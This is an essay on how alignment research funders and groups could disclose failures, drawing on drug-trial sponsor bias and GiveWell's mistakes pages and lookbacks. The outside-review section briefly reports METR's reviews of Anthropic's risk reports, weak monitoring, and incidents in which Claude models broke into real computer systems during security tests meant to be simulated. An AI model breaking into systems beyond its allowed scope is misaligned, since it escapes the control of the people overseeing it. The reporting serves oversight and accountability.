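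Foundations can also be reluctant to discuss their own failures. *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2018) describes a survey of 119 foundation chief executives in which 37% hesitated to share information about mistakes or failures and 34% felt pressure from their boards to withhold it.

### What drug trials show about sponsors

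Medicine has much better data on whether the funding source affects what researchers report. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

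Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the finding about results and low for the finding about conclusions.

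Ordinary quality checks didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as unsponsored ones on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (ratio 0.83). Companies may partly be choosing to test products likely to work, but that wouldn't explain this mismatch.

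Animal research suggests that conclusions can be biased even when results aren't. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that studies without industry funding found larger effects. But 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies favoured the drug in their conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

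Having other funders may help. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92.1% of trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Trials with mixed funding may differ in other ways, so the extra funders may not explain the gap.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Coefficient Giving has much less reason than a drug company to push researchers toward a particular answer. A drug company makes money when its drug looks effective, but Coefficient Giving makes nothing when a research agenda looks promising, and it wastes millions if it keeps funding one that isn't.

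The grantee still has a reason to report success, and so may the person who chose the grantee. Ryan Kidd, a Manifund regrantor, wrote on the site that the success of the projects Kidd funds is "probably a determining factor" in whether Kidd remains a regrantor. Kidd mentioned this as a conflict of interest when funding a study of impact, and asked for its key results to be public so that others could spot discrepancies. Grantees may also guess at what a funder wants when it wants nothing in particular. Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* says that applicants can take even casual interest as encouragement to put a lot of work into a plan.

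Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as through the framing of the question, the choice of results to report and the wording of the conclusions. A grantee hoping for renewal could shape all of these to please a funder without being asked.

But the Cochrane figures can't show how often that happens. Many of the independent researchers in the comparison presumably needed their next grant too, from a government or a charity. The ratio of 1.27 therefore measures the extra effect of a sponsor with a product to sell, and any bias from wanting a renewal could be present on both sides. So the drug evidence is a better guide to safety research that AI companies fund on their own models than to research funded by philanthropists.

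### The case for private reports

A grantee can tell a funder things on the phone that would be unkind or unwise to publish, for example that a colleague wasn't up to the job or that a partner organisation let the team down. *Can We Talk*, an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, argues that it would be "reckless" for most nonprofits to tell supporters about all their challenges, and recommends confidential surveys instead. If every check-in became public, grantees would probably say less in them, and funders would make worse decisions.

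A private report still goes to the funder, who can end the grant. Private reports are probably franker than public ones when grantees mainly fear embarrassment, but not when they mainly fear losing their income. The opinion piece recommends confidential surveys, which avoid this problem because the funder doesn't learn who said what, but this also prevents the funder from learning which project is failing.

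A frank private report also helps only the people who receive it. In the invented lie-detection example, a phone call might have saved one funder's money, but a second team with a different funder would still have built the same probe.

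## Public mistakes pages at GiveWell and similar organizations

A mistakes page is a public list of an organisation's errors, which the organisation adds to as it finds more. GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches health and development charities and recommends a few of them to donors, has kept one for more than a decade. It has also left old versions online, so readers can see what it later changed or removed.

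GiveWell is relevant to alignment partly because Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was part of it until June 2017. GiveWell funds only organisations that accept public discussion of their results, good and bad, and says it expects the same of itself.

### The promotion episode of 2007

In December 2007, GiveWell's founders, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, tried to publicize the organization by posting comments about it on many blogs. They gave only their first names and didn't mention that they worked there. In a smaller number of comments and emails, they deliberately hid who they were.

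GiveWell published an account of what had happened, apologised, and wrote to all its existing donors. Its board met, imposed penalties, made them public and released an audio recording of the meeting. It also began to supervise the staff more closely, especially their public communications. The mistakes page doesn't list the penalties, but refers readers to a separate page about the board meeting.

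GiveWell made its description of the episode less flattering over time, which organisations seldom do. In the 2015 version of the page, GiveWell noted in brackets that the founders "did use our real first names", which sounds like a small defence. By March 2019, GiveWell had replaced this with an admission that the founders had left out their surnames and their connection to the organisation.

### What an entry contains

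Each entry has a title with dates, a passage headed "How we fell short" and another on the steps GiveWell has taken to improve. One entry from 2014 describes how Hassenfeld asked a fairly new analyst to update a report on cash transfers. The analyst's changes altered one of the report's conclusions. A summer analyst checked the page, and GiveWell published it before a more experienced colleague noticed that it misstated the organisation's view. The entry names Hassenfeld but neither analyst.

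GiveWell responded by requiring everyone previously responsible for a page to approve changes to it before publication. In October 2016 it added a note saying it no longer required this. Such notes sometimes let readers tell whether a remedy lasted, which a one-off postmortem can't show.

Many entries also list the time or money lost. GiveWell spent about 75 hours managing volunteers whose work had little value, asked about 50 job applicants to complete a test that took 6 to 10 hours, and lost $4,600 to someone who posed as a donor and asked for a refund in cryptocurrency.

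### How many entries concern a wrong recommendation

The 2015 version covers 2006 to 2014 and has 12 major and 32 smaller entries. They fall roughly into three groups:

| Kind of error | Major | Smaller | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process: how GiveWell ran itself and planned its work | 6 | 16 | For about seven months in 2008, it failed to record visits to its website |
| Communication: what it told people, or revealed by accident | 5 | 12 | It told donors that gifts to one charity carried no fees, when they did |
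| Judgement: how it assessed charities, evidence or grants | 1 | 4 | It misread a charity's budget before making a $125,000 grant |

Some of the process errors were also poor decisions about priorities, so another reader might count about a dozen errors of judgement instead of five. On either count, most of the mistakes listed are not errors of judgement.

In two of the five judgement entries, GiveWell says it divided money badly. In 2007 it had committed to making one equal grant for each cause, so it funded a poverty charity despite very low confidence in all the applicants, while a second promising life-saving charity got nothing. In 2014 it finished its analysis too late and recommended that Good Ventures give somewhat too much to one charity and too little to another. It then adjusted its advice to other donors to compensate.

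GiveWell does not say in any of the 44 entries that its researchers recommended a charity they should have rejected. The closest entry is about a web developer who accidentally restored an old homepage in February 2014 that listed the Against Malaria Foundation as a top charity. GiveWell took three weeks to notice, and 98 people went from the homepage to its page about that charity.

GiveWell's mistakes page contains much more about its website than about whether its recommendations were right. This may be because GiveWell has made few bad recommendations, or because it has discussed them elsewhere. In 2025, it told a commenter that it had previously reviewed how its recommended charities performed and had assessed major failures.

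### What GiveWell removed and added

| Version | Major | Smaller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| March 2019 | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| April 2024 | 11 | 29 | 40 |
| November 2025 | 11 | 32 | 43 |

Between the 2015 and 2019 versions of its mistakes page, GiveWell removed 17 entries, 16 of them about process. On the current page, GiveWell explains that it leaves out missteps "where the main cost was to our productivity or growth" and small research errors that it has corrected. It aims to include preventable mistakes that may have affected its decisions and taught it something, especially any that might make donors reconsider giving.

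This is a sensible rule for a page aimed at donors, who have little need to know that the website was down one night in 2010. But GiveWell also removed the entries that most resemble a failed research project. One was about a report on equality of opportunity in the United States. In February 2010, GiveWell predicted that the report wouldn't take much of its founders' time, but it badly underestimated the work. It published the report that November and concluded that it wasn't very valuable. Another entry described how GiveWell spent months studying the Carter Center, a charity whose programmes had impressed it, before establishing how the charity divided its money between them. The current rule excludes mistakes like these, which take up time a research group could have spent on something better.

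Entries added since 2015 are more often about research. GiveWell admitted in 2024 that it had put raw data into its models without checking whether the numbers made sense. As a result, it had in effect assumed that the rotavirus vaccine prevents almost no deaths from diarrhoea in India, although a trial there had found that the vaccine cut severe stomach illness by 54%. Another entry concerns a forecast from late 2021, when GiveWell expected to raise $1 billion a year by 2025 and told donors it was holding money back for lack of good grants. The forecast was far too high, and many donors kept believing that GiveWell had more money than it could spend.

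### The entry on unpublished research

The longest-running problem on the current page is GiveWell's failure to publish all its research. In early 2016 it began reviewing the evidence for many health and poverty programmes. By the end of 2018 it had published only about 10 interim reports from this work, and it called the unpublished remainder "a substantial failure to be transparent". It didn't think publication would have changed its recommendations, but it acknowledged that writing up research and getting comments had sometimes changed its conclusions.

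GiveWell planned to make progress in 2020 but did not post its next update until September 2023. In November 2025 it reported that it had published 50 pages about grants in eight months, more than in all of 2024. Another 22 were overdue by its three-month target, including 8 for grants it had approved more than six months earlier.

GiveWell has given up on publishing some of its charity reviews. Its mistakes page now has a separate entry for the unpublished reviews from 2017 to 2019, which says they are out of date and will never be published. The entry's title gives the problem an end date, even though readers still don't have the reviews.

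An open entry therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the problem or even report on it regularly. But it preserves the original promise, so GiveWell has to explain a missed target in the same place where it set the target. MIRI's encouraging early reports and its later admission of failure are in separate documents, which makes the change harder to notice.

### Mishandled incentives to share information

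Publishing bad news about other organisations can discourage them from sharing it. In November 2009, GiveWell wrote a blog post about the Acumen Fund, which invests in businesses that serve poor people. The post paraphrased things Acumen's staff had said while applying for a grant. An Acumen representative complained that this looked like a "bait and switch", as though GiveWell had used the application to collect material for a negative article.

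GiveWell denied this. It said it had invited Acumen to apply because it hoped for a strong application, and that it would have written something similar if Acumen had refused to talk. But it usually checked with organisations before publishing criticism based on information they had volunteered, and this time it hadn't. GiveWell concedes in its entry that the post gave the impression that charities that share more get worse coverage. It told Acumen that it regretted the incident, and it still says on the page that it struggles to balance disclosure against the risk of discouraging charities from sharing information.

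Funders of alignment research would face the same difficulty if they published what grantees tell them in check-ins. Manifund's mild public doubts about three grants led to two defensive notes, even though the doubts weren't based on anything the grantees had said in confidence.

### Red teaming

GiveWell also searches for mistakes in its own work. Between August and November 2023, in an exercise called red teaming, about five of its researchers spent two weeks on each of its four top charities, looking for ways their colleagues' analysis could be wrong. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) predicted that fixing the problems they found would lead to $5 million to $40 million in grants GiveWell wouldn't otherwise have made, and prevent a similar amount that it would have made, out of about $325 million that year.

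GiveWell later checked the prediction in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025). It estimated that the exercise had led to about $37 million in new grants and prevented about $20 million in other grants. Both figures are within the predicted ranges, but the ranges were wide and nobody can observe which grants GiveWell would have made without the exercise.

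The report lists four mistakes and ten neglected areas, and scores GiveWell's progress on each from 0 to 10. The scores run from 4 to 8, so GiveWell doesn't consider any of the 14 problems solved. The most expensive mistake was relying on a single source for how many people a disease kills. After comparing several sources, GiveWell found it had badly underestimated malaria in Chad, and it directed over $29 million to malaria programmes there. GiveWell also made a large correction that changed no grants. It had assumed that 5–10% of people would get mosquito nets without its campaigns, but it now thinks that about 25–30% of children under five would use nets from other sources, which makes the campaigns 20–25% less cost-effective.

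Staff who examine their colleagues' work may share the same blind spots. One of the four mistakes was that GiveWell had consulted too few outside experts, and outsiders were the ones who warned that its assumptions about how long nets last might be too optimistic. GiveWell had also paid outsiders for critiques in 2022. According to GiveWell's *The Winners of the Change Our Mind Contest*, it expected the entries to move some money between programmes but probably not to change which charities it recommended.

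All three entries that GiveWell has added to its mistakes page since April 2024 came from the red teaming. This suggests that what the page lists depends heavily on whether somebody is looking for errors, and that a group that never looked could keep a short list in good faith.

### The first lookbacks

In July 2025, GiveWell published its first two formal lookbacks on past grants. Their current estimates are in GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025):

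| Grant | Deaths averted, as first expected | Deaths averted, latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, small payments to parents in Nigeria who have their children vaccinated ($17 million) | 4,300 | 7,900 |
| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A for young children in Nigeria ($5.5 million spent in the first two years) | 2,200 | 450 |

New Incentives did better mainly because enrolling each child cost about $20 instead of $40. Helen Keller Intl did worse because fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had thought, and more would have received supplements anyway.

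GiveWell first reported, on July 9, that its $120 million in grants to New Incentives had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. Twelve days later it found an error in the calculation, posted a notice, and began checking both lookbacks. The corrected figure was about 45,000. GiveWell also decided that its original framing had been misleading, because it counted money the charity hadn't spent yet and babies it hadn't enrolled. It therefore switched to reporting on the first $17 million.

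The mistake made GiveWell look less successful than it was, so it was easier to admit than an exaggeration would have been. But GiveWell announced it before finishing the new calculation, and kept the faulty version online with a warning at the top. An EA Forum user had separately spent 90 minutes checking the first figure and thought it was about twice as high as was plausible. Vicky, a GiveWell research associate, replied that the user had counted only one year's children, and that GiveWell was still looking into other discrepancies. GiveWell didn't explain in its correction how it found the error, which had made the figure too low rather than too high.

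GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on New Incentives also scores 21 forecasts GiveWell had made about the programme. Only 8 were accurate, and GiveWell admits it never explicitly predicted some of the most important things, such as how many children would enrol.

A later lookback covered a much more expensive disappointment, the roughly $65 million that GiveWell gave the nonprofit Evidence Action in 2022 for dispensers that let people add chlorine to their drinking water. In the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), GiveWell's staff said that about a third as many people were treating their water as GiveWell had expected. They first became suspicious when a separate study in Kenya found less chlorine than Evidence Action's own monitoring had. Independent surveys confirmed the gap. GiveWell thinks the monitoring staff departed from their written instructions, for example when choosing which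 households to visit.

GiveWell didn't renew the funding, but it thanked Evidence Action for helping to identify the discrepancy. Evidence Action published its own account, *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard*, which says that 70% fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than its monitoring had indicated. Evidence Action cooperated with an investigation that cost it a large grant. Few alignment groups have funders who pay for independent checks, so few have had to decide whether to cooperate with one that could cost them a grant.

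Neither disappointing grant has an entry on the mistakes page. GiveWell last updated the page in November 2025, which may have been too early to include the dispensers. The vitamin A result was already public by then, but the page mentions only one of its causes, outdated surveys of vitamin A deficiency, and not the grant itself. So donors can find GiveWell's most important wrong predictions in the lookbacks but not on the mistakes page.

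In the webinar, Hassenfeld admitted that GiveWell hadn't always assessed its past grants as well as it should have. He said such assessments, called lookbacks, are extremely rare among funders, partly because it is hard to gather and interpret information afterwards. GiveWell began doing lookbacks 18 years after it was founded, when its research team had grown considerably.

### Other organisations' pages

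Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, keeps a similar page. The largest number on it is $96 million, the amount by which the organization misrecorded a recurring donation from 2014 to 2023. The error distorted the total on its front page. It removed the recurring donation, corrected the past figures, and set up an alert for very large reported gifts. It says the error didn't affect its evaluations of its own impact.

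Other entries describe smaller mistakes that reveal more about judgement. Giving What We Can told visitors that it "found four high-impact cause areas", which implied research it hadn't done. It also encouraged student groups to run pledge drives, and some young people made a career-long promise without being urged to think it through.

Some of the mistakes date from 2016 to 2020, when Giving What We Can was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They include the decision to assign very little staff time to Giving What We Can after the merger. The Centre and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, have also published lists of their mistakes.

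Giving What We Can says that its list isn't exhaustive, mostly covers mistakes that affected outsiders, and omits many inefficiencies in its projects. It advises readers to look at its work directly "rather than just taking our word for things". The page lists its last update as April 2023. Readers can't tell whether the organisation has made no notable mistakes since then or has stopped recording them, the same ambiguity that protects silent researchers in Dye's model.

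An organisation can also correct an error without keeping a permanent list. The Life You Can Save, which also recommends charities, explained in *Reporting Correction to Our 2020 Metrics* that it had misunderstood the size of one donation and therefore overstated several of its main results. Such a notice helps people who rely on those results, but it's harder for a new donor to find than a permanent list.

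It isn't clear how many alignment organisations keep a standing list of their mistakes. The self-assessments in earlier sections are one-off documents, comments, or notes on particular posts.

### Why a research bet is harder to list

Some mistakes in alignment research would fit easily on a mistakes page like GiveWell's. Google accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, and Redwood described its injury classifier too positively. Few people would dispute that these were errors, and both organisations could say how they responded.

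GiveWell looks for preventable errors, but a research agenda that fails may not have been a mistake to try. Soares couldn't say why MIRI's programme had failed, so MIRI couldn't have known whether the failure was preventable or how to respond. If the programme had been a reasonable bet, calling it a mistake would be unfair and might discourage other people from taking risks. But if a mistakes page leaves out every reasonable bet that failed, other researchers won't learn from it which ideas have already been tried.

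People on the same project may also disagree about whether it failed. Members of DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, differed over how much weight to give their own probing experiment. A mistakes page normally presents one view for the whole organisation, so a team that disagrees like this might publish nothing, or only what everyone accepts.

Even GiveWell, which can count vaccinated children and test water for chlorine, needed years to discover how some of its grants had gone. It can also be unsure in which direction it was wrong. GiveWell warns on its mistakes page that it may have underestimated how fast vaccination was rising in Nigeria without New Incentives, which would have made the programme seem more cost-effective than it was. When GiveWell examined the data, it instead raised its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness by 8–20%. Alignment researchers have no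 equivalent of the chlorine test, and they may have to wait much longer to learn whether an idea works.

GiveWell could most easily list misjudgements where it had already published a number. It had hoped to complete 9 to 14 reports on health and poverty programmes in 2014 and completed two. It had also expected to raise $1 billion a year by 2025. People could see that these forecasts had failed without agreeing on why. OpenAI's Superalignment plan was specific enough for a similar entry, but most alignment agendas don't include a date or a number.

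## Practices that would make self-assessments more informative

Since few alignment agendas include a forecast that could later prove wrong, the first improvements would have to come before the research starts.

### Cruxes and stopping conditions

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes that people state the cruxes behind their important decisions, admit when a belief turns out to be false, and say publicly when their reasons change. He thinks that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic not advance AI capabilities, employees and the wider community could have responded properly when the company began to do so. Ngo wants individuals to make these statements because he thinks group statements tend to become "accountability sinks", where nobody in particular is answerable for a change.

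A research agenda also needs a stopping condition, which is a crux with a date and a consequence attached. Christiano, for instance, could have announced that he would reconsider his decision to build RLHF early if debate hadn't given interesting results on fairly small language models by a certain year. Readers might then have noticed, years before he admitted it in a comment thread, that one of his main reasons for starting with RLHF was failing.

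Nobody seems to have tested whether published cruxes make alignment researchers change course sooner. Trying them would take little effort, since Coefficient Giving's investigators already write down predictions when they recommend a grant, and a grantee could add a public one in an afternoon. The bigger drawback is lost flexibility. A good project can miss its date for a mundane reason, and researchers who are exploring may not know what they expect to find. Those researchers could set a time limit instead, for example by promising that two people will work for a year and then publish whatever they have.

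The easiest way to game the rule is to be vague. Ngo's own deadline for making significant progress has this weakness. A team can also choose a date that falls after its next grant renewal, or swap in a new crux whenever an old one fails. Ngo's rule allows such swaps if the team announces them, so readers should count them. A single change may mean that the team has learned something, but repeated changes look like excuses.

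### A test and baseline fixed in advance

Some scientific journals already accept registered reports, for which researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% figure is implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis had been correct, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting a real effect, and psychology experiments usually have a much lower chance.

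The format may not explain the whole gap. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted the original results, and researchers may choose the format for their riskier ideas. But even among those that tested something new, about half supported the hypothesis, far below 96%.

If DeepMind's team had posted a plan for its sparse autoencoder test, it would have had to report its later clean-up of the training data as a departure from that plan, ideally with results from before and after the clean-up.

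Fully reviewing a test plan in advance could take months, which is a long time when models change so quickly. Posting a dated plan publicly gives most of the benefit in a day, but nobody has checked the plan, and the team might already have run the test privately. The team can address the second problem by committing to run the test on a model that no one has released yet.

Researchers can also register an unfairly easy test, such as a comparison with a baseline that reads only the end of each text. A sceptic should therefore choose the baseline, or at least have a chance to object to it. None of this helps much with theoretical work such as MIRI's, where it is hard to know what a test would look like.

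### A closing note for every funded agenda

A funder could require researchers to publish a short note whenever a grant ends, explaining what they tried, what happened, what it cost, why they stopped or continued, and what they are keeping private. The funder's grant page would show the note's due date and, if it did not arrive, the words "not received".

Marking a note as overdue may be more useful than many of the notes themselves. In Dye's model of disclosure, people can hide bad news because nobody else knows whether they have any. The overdue label shows readers that there is something to ask about.

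Outsiders often learn that a project has ended only because someone happens to mention it. Ngo writes in his history that a DeepMind team was building Gaia, a huge virtual world where AI agents could evolve by hunting and eating one another, and that he doesn't think anything came of it. In a footnote, he says he knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and that "neither went very far". A philanthropist's rule wouldn't have covered either company, so companies would have to adopt the practice themselves or governments would have to require it.

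The cost of writing a self-assessment looks small for large grants. Coefficient Giving and Manifund together made 460 AI safety grants in 2025, worth a little over $400 million. If each self-assessment took ten hours at $100 an hour, the total would be $460,000, or about 0.1% of the money granted. But $1,000 per grant is nearly 4% of Manifund's average grant of $26,000, so someone with a grant that small should be able to finish the self-assessment in half an hour.

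Researchers could fill the note with vague phrases like "we learned a great deal", or avoid writing it by calling a dead agenda dormant. The deadline should therefore depend on when the grant ends, whatever the researchers say about the agenda. The funder could also ask for specific facts and accept "withheld" as an answer, so that omissions are at least visible.

### The note MIRI could have published

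Such a note for MIRI in December 2020 might have read as follows. The wording is invented, but the facts come from what MIRI had made public by then, and the blanks mark what only MIRI could have supplied.

> In 2017 we began looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and steer from the start, without relying on gradient descent. Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein devised the programme, and it has been our largest focus over the last few years.
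>
> It has largely failed, in the sense that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer have enough hope in it to make it their main work. A year ago, Soares predicted exciting results reasonably soon. We have made only limited progress since. *(Blank: the early feats that we thought would show progress, and which of them we achieved.)*
>
> We don't know whether the cause was our own mistakes, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. *(Blank: how likely we think each one is.)* We also think the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI may arrive. *(Blank: how soon we think that is.)*
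>
> MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019 and will spend slightly more than $7.4 million this year, on this programme and everything else. *(Blank: the programme's share, and the person-years it took.)* Open Philanthropy has given us $4.38 million of this year's support. *(Blank: when somebody first suggested stopping, and who decided to go on.)*
>
> Most of the results are private, because they might help people build dangerous AI. *(Blank: when we will reconsider this.)* Some staff are leaving, some are moving to other projects, and some are trying to rescue the work. *(Blank: when we will report how the rescue went.)*

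A determined reader could have found almost everything in the filled-in parts in MIRI's posts. The seven blanks are more useful. Only the first requires anything close to a technical idea, and MIRI could have filled it with a number, such as two feats out of nine. The second matters most to anyone thinking of trying again.

MIRI might have had good reasons to leave some of these blank. For example, giving its expected date for AGI could have started a distracting argument, and saying who wanted to stop might have embarrassed a colleague. But readers could at least have asked about a blank, whereas noticing what is missing from a long and friendly update takes some expertise.

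### Outside review

Researchers fill in their own closing notes, so somebody else should sometimes check them. The most developed example is outside review of AI companies' assessments of their own models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe was low. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, then reviewed parts of that argument.

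Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, asked whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the company was right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

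METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic matter more here than the agreement, because a conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities becomes weaker with each more capable model. Someone who heard only that METR agreed might have felt reassured about the next model too.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to only minor changes and didn't alter their conclusions. But Anthropic did leave some examples out of the public version of its risk report. METR had read an internal version, and the omitted examples made METR think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version can't judge how serious those examples were.

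METR's next assessment looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR got much more access this time but could publish much less of the evidence. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

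*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between the private and public versions of Anthropic's risk report that became known. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

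Reviewers also catch plain errors. In its review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed based only on what Anthropic presented.

Preparing for a reviewer can itself expose a mistake. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts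 and found nothing else as serious.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an evaluator did a good job, and companies can get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra works with METR and so has an interest in the reputation of evaluators, but publishing this evidence would make METR's own work easier to criticise. The same reasoning suggests that any review should disclose who chose the reviewer, who paid, and whether the researchers could veto the result.

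Small alignment groups can't expect a thorough critical review, because there are too few qualified reviewers and one review can take about 100 hours. A group could instead ask a known sceptic to spend a day on its closing note, and publish the reply alongside it. Funders could pay for longer reviews of their most expensive agendas, and should pick the reviewers themselves.

### Funders' failed bets, and a promise that grantees can check

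A funder that asks grantees to admit failures could begin by publishing how often its own past grants met their goals, compared with the odds it gave them at the start. If 13 of 40 projects that it had rated at 50% succeeded, it was too optimistic, and it can say so without naming any grantees. GiveWell's lookbacks go further by naming the charities. The defensive notes on Manifund's review of its own grants suggest that many funders would find this unpleasant.

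A funder could game such a list by including only small or old grants. This would be harder if the funder also stated how many grants it made in the period, how many it checked and how it chose which ones to check.

A funder can promise to treat a failure that a grantee reports no worse than one the funder discovers itself, and to treat a concealed failure much more harshly. It shouldn't go as far as promising never to penalise an admission, because it ought to stop funding ideas that don't work.

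Funders could also make it less frightening to stop a failing project. Suppose a team has a two-year grant of $1 million and realises after one year that its idea is hopeless. Under an ordinary grant, it might spend the remaining $500,000 anyway. If the funder instead let a team that admitted this keep six months' funding, or $250,000, to write up the failure and plan something else, the funder would save the other $250,000. A few teams might propose doomed projects to get this money, but they would have trouble doing so more than once.

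Grantees may not believe a funder's promise that admitting failure won't hurt their chances of future funding, since the funder can always find another reason to reject them. A funder could report each year how many grantees admitted missing their main goal and how many of those later received money for different work, so that applicants could see whether it keeps the promise. Small funders would have to pool several years of data, because figures based on a handful of cases would be noisy and might identify people.

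### More funders, and more chances to back something harmful

Lewars would rather have two funders of Coefficient Giving's current size than one twice as large. A second large funder would give a group that has admitted a failure another chance at funding. But Lewars warns that when several funders can each act alone, a harmful project can go ahead if only the most optimistic of them supports it.

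Both effects follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, and a 30% chance of supporting a particular group that has admitted a failure. If they all decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is:

| Number of funders | Harmful project gets money | Candid group gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
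| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 15 | 79% | more than 99% |

The percentages are invented, and real funders don't decide independently. If new funders hire from the same small circle and think alike, both columns rise much more slowly, so the candid group gains less, but the danger is also smaller.

Lewars answers that he wants a handful of large professional funders, probably fewer than fifteen, who could consult each other before backing anything risky. He adds that a lone funder can also make a harmful grant, and has no peer to talk it out of one. That is a reasonable answer on safety, but it makes candor riskier for the groups seeking money. Funders who consult each other will also share which groups have failed, and might then turn a group down together. They could limit this by routinely sharing warnings about harm but judging disappointing results independently.

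More funders would also compete for the few experienced grantmakers, sometimes pay for the same work twice, and give researchers more applications to write. A group might describe its last project differently to each funder, but a public closing note would make that harder.

### Objections

Admissions of failure can become performative, since some people are good at sounding sorry and readers who admire vulnerability encourage more of it. Closing notes help a little because they record amounts, dates and results, and details such as person-years spent win little admiration. A team could still confess to a small error in order to hide a large one, and only somebody with access to the work could discover that.

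The complaint about paperwork is fair when the reports go unread. Some of Coefficient Giving's grantees already write reports that its staff typically never see, and another such document would be a waste. A funder should ask for a closing note only if it intends to publish it, and might drop a private form in exchange. Small groups and people working alone would still bear more of the burden, so the shorter version for small grants is essential.

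Dangerous findings are harder to handle. As Ngo understands it, Janus, an independent researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting (having a model reason step by step to get better answers) more than a year before it became mainstream, and didn't publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. Requiring researchers to publish such findings would do harm. But a project's cost, its dates and the likely cause of its failure are rarely dangerous to disclose, and METR's table shows that a reviewer can describe the kind of evidence it is withholding. However, if a team publishes its harmless failures and withholds only its dangerous successes, competitors can infer where to look from what is withheld. A team that worries about this has to withhold some dull results as well, so readers will sometimes learn less than they safely could.

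The last objection is that criticising incomplete honesty teaches people to say nothing. Christiano published a review of his work on RLHF and Ngo called it defensive, while several equally influential people published no review and together received one sentence. Companies face the same problem, because a company that records no mishaps gives commentators much less to write about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz goes through several mishaps from Anthropic's August report, such as training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

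Readers should still criticize partial accounts, because Habryka's objections to Christiano's review improved the record. But they could spend more of their effort on people who have published nothing, and a public list of overdue notes would give them somewhere to start.
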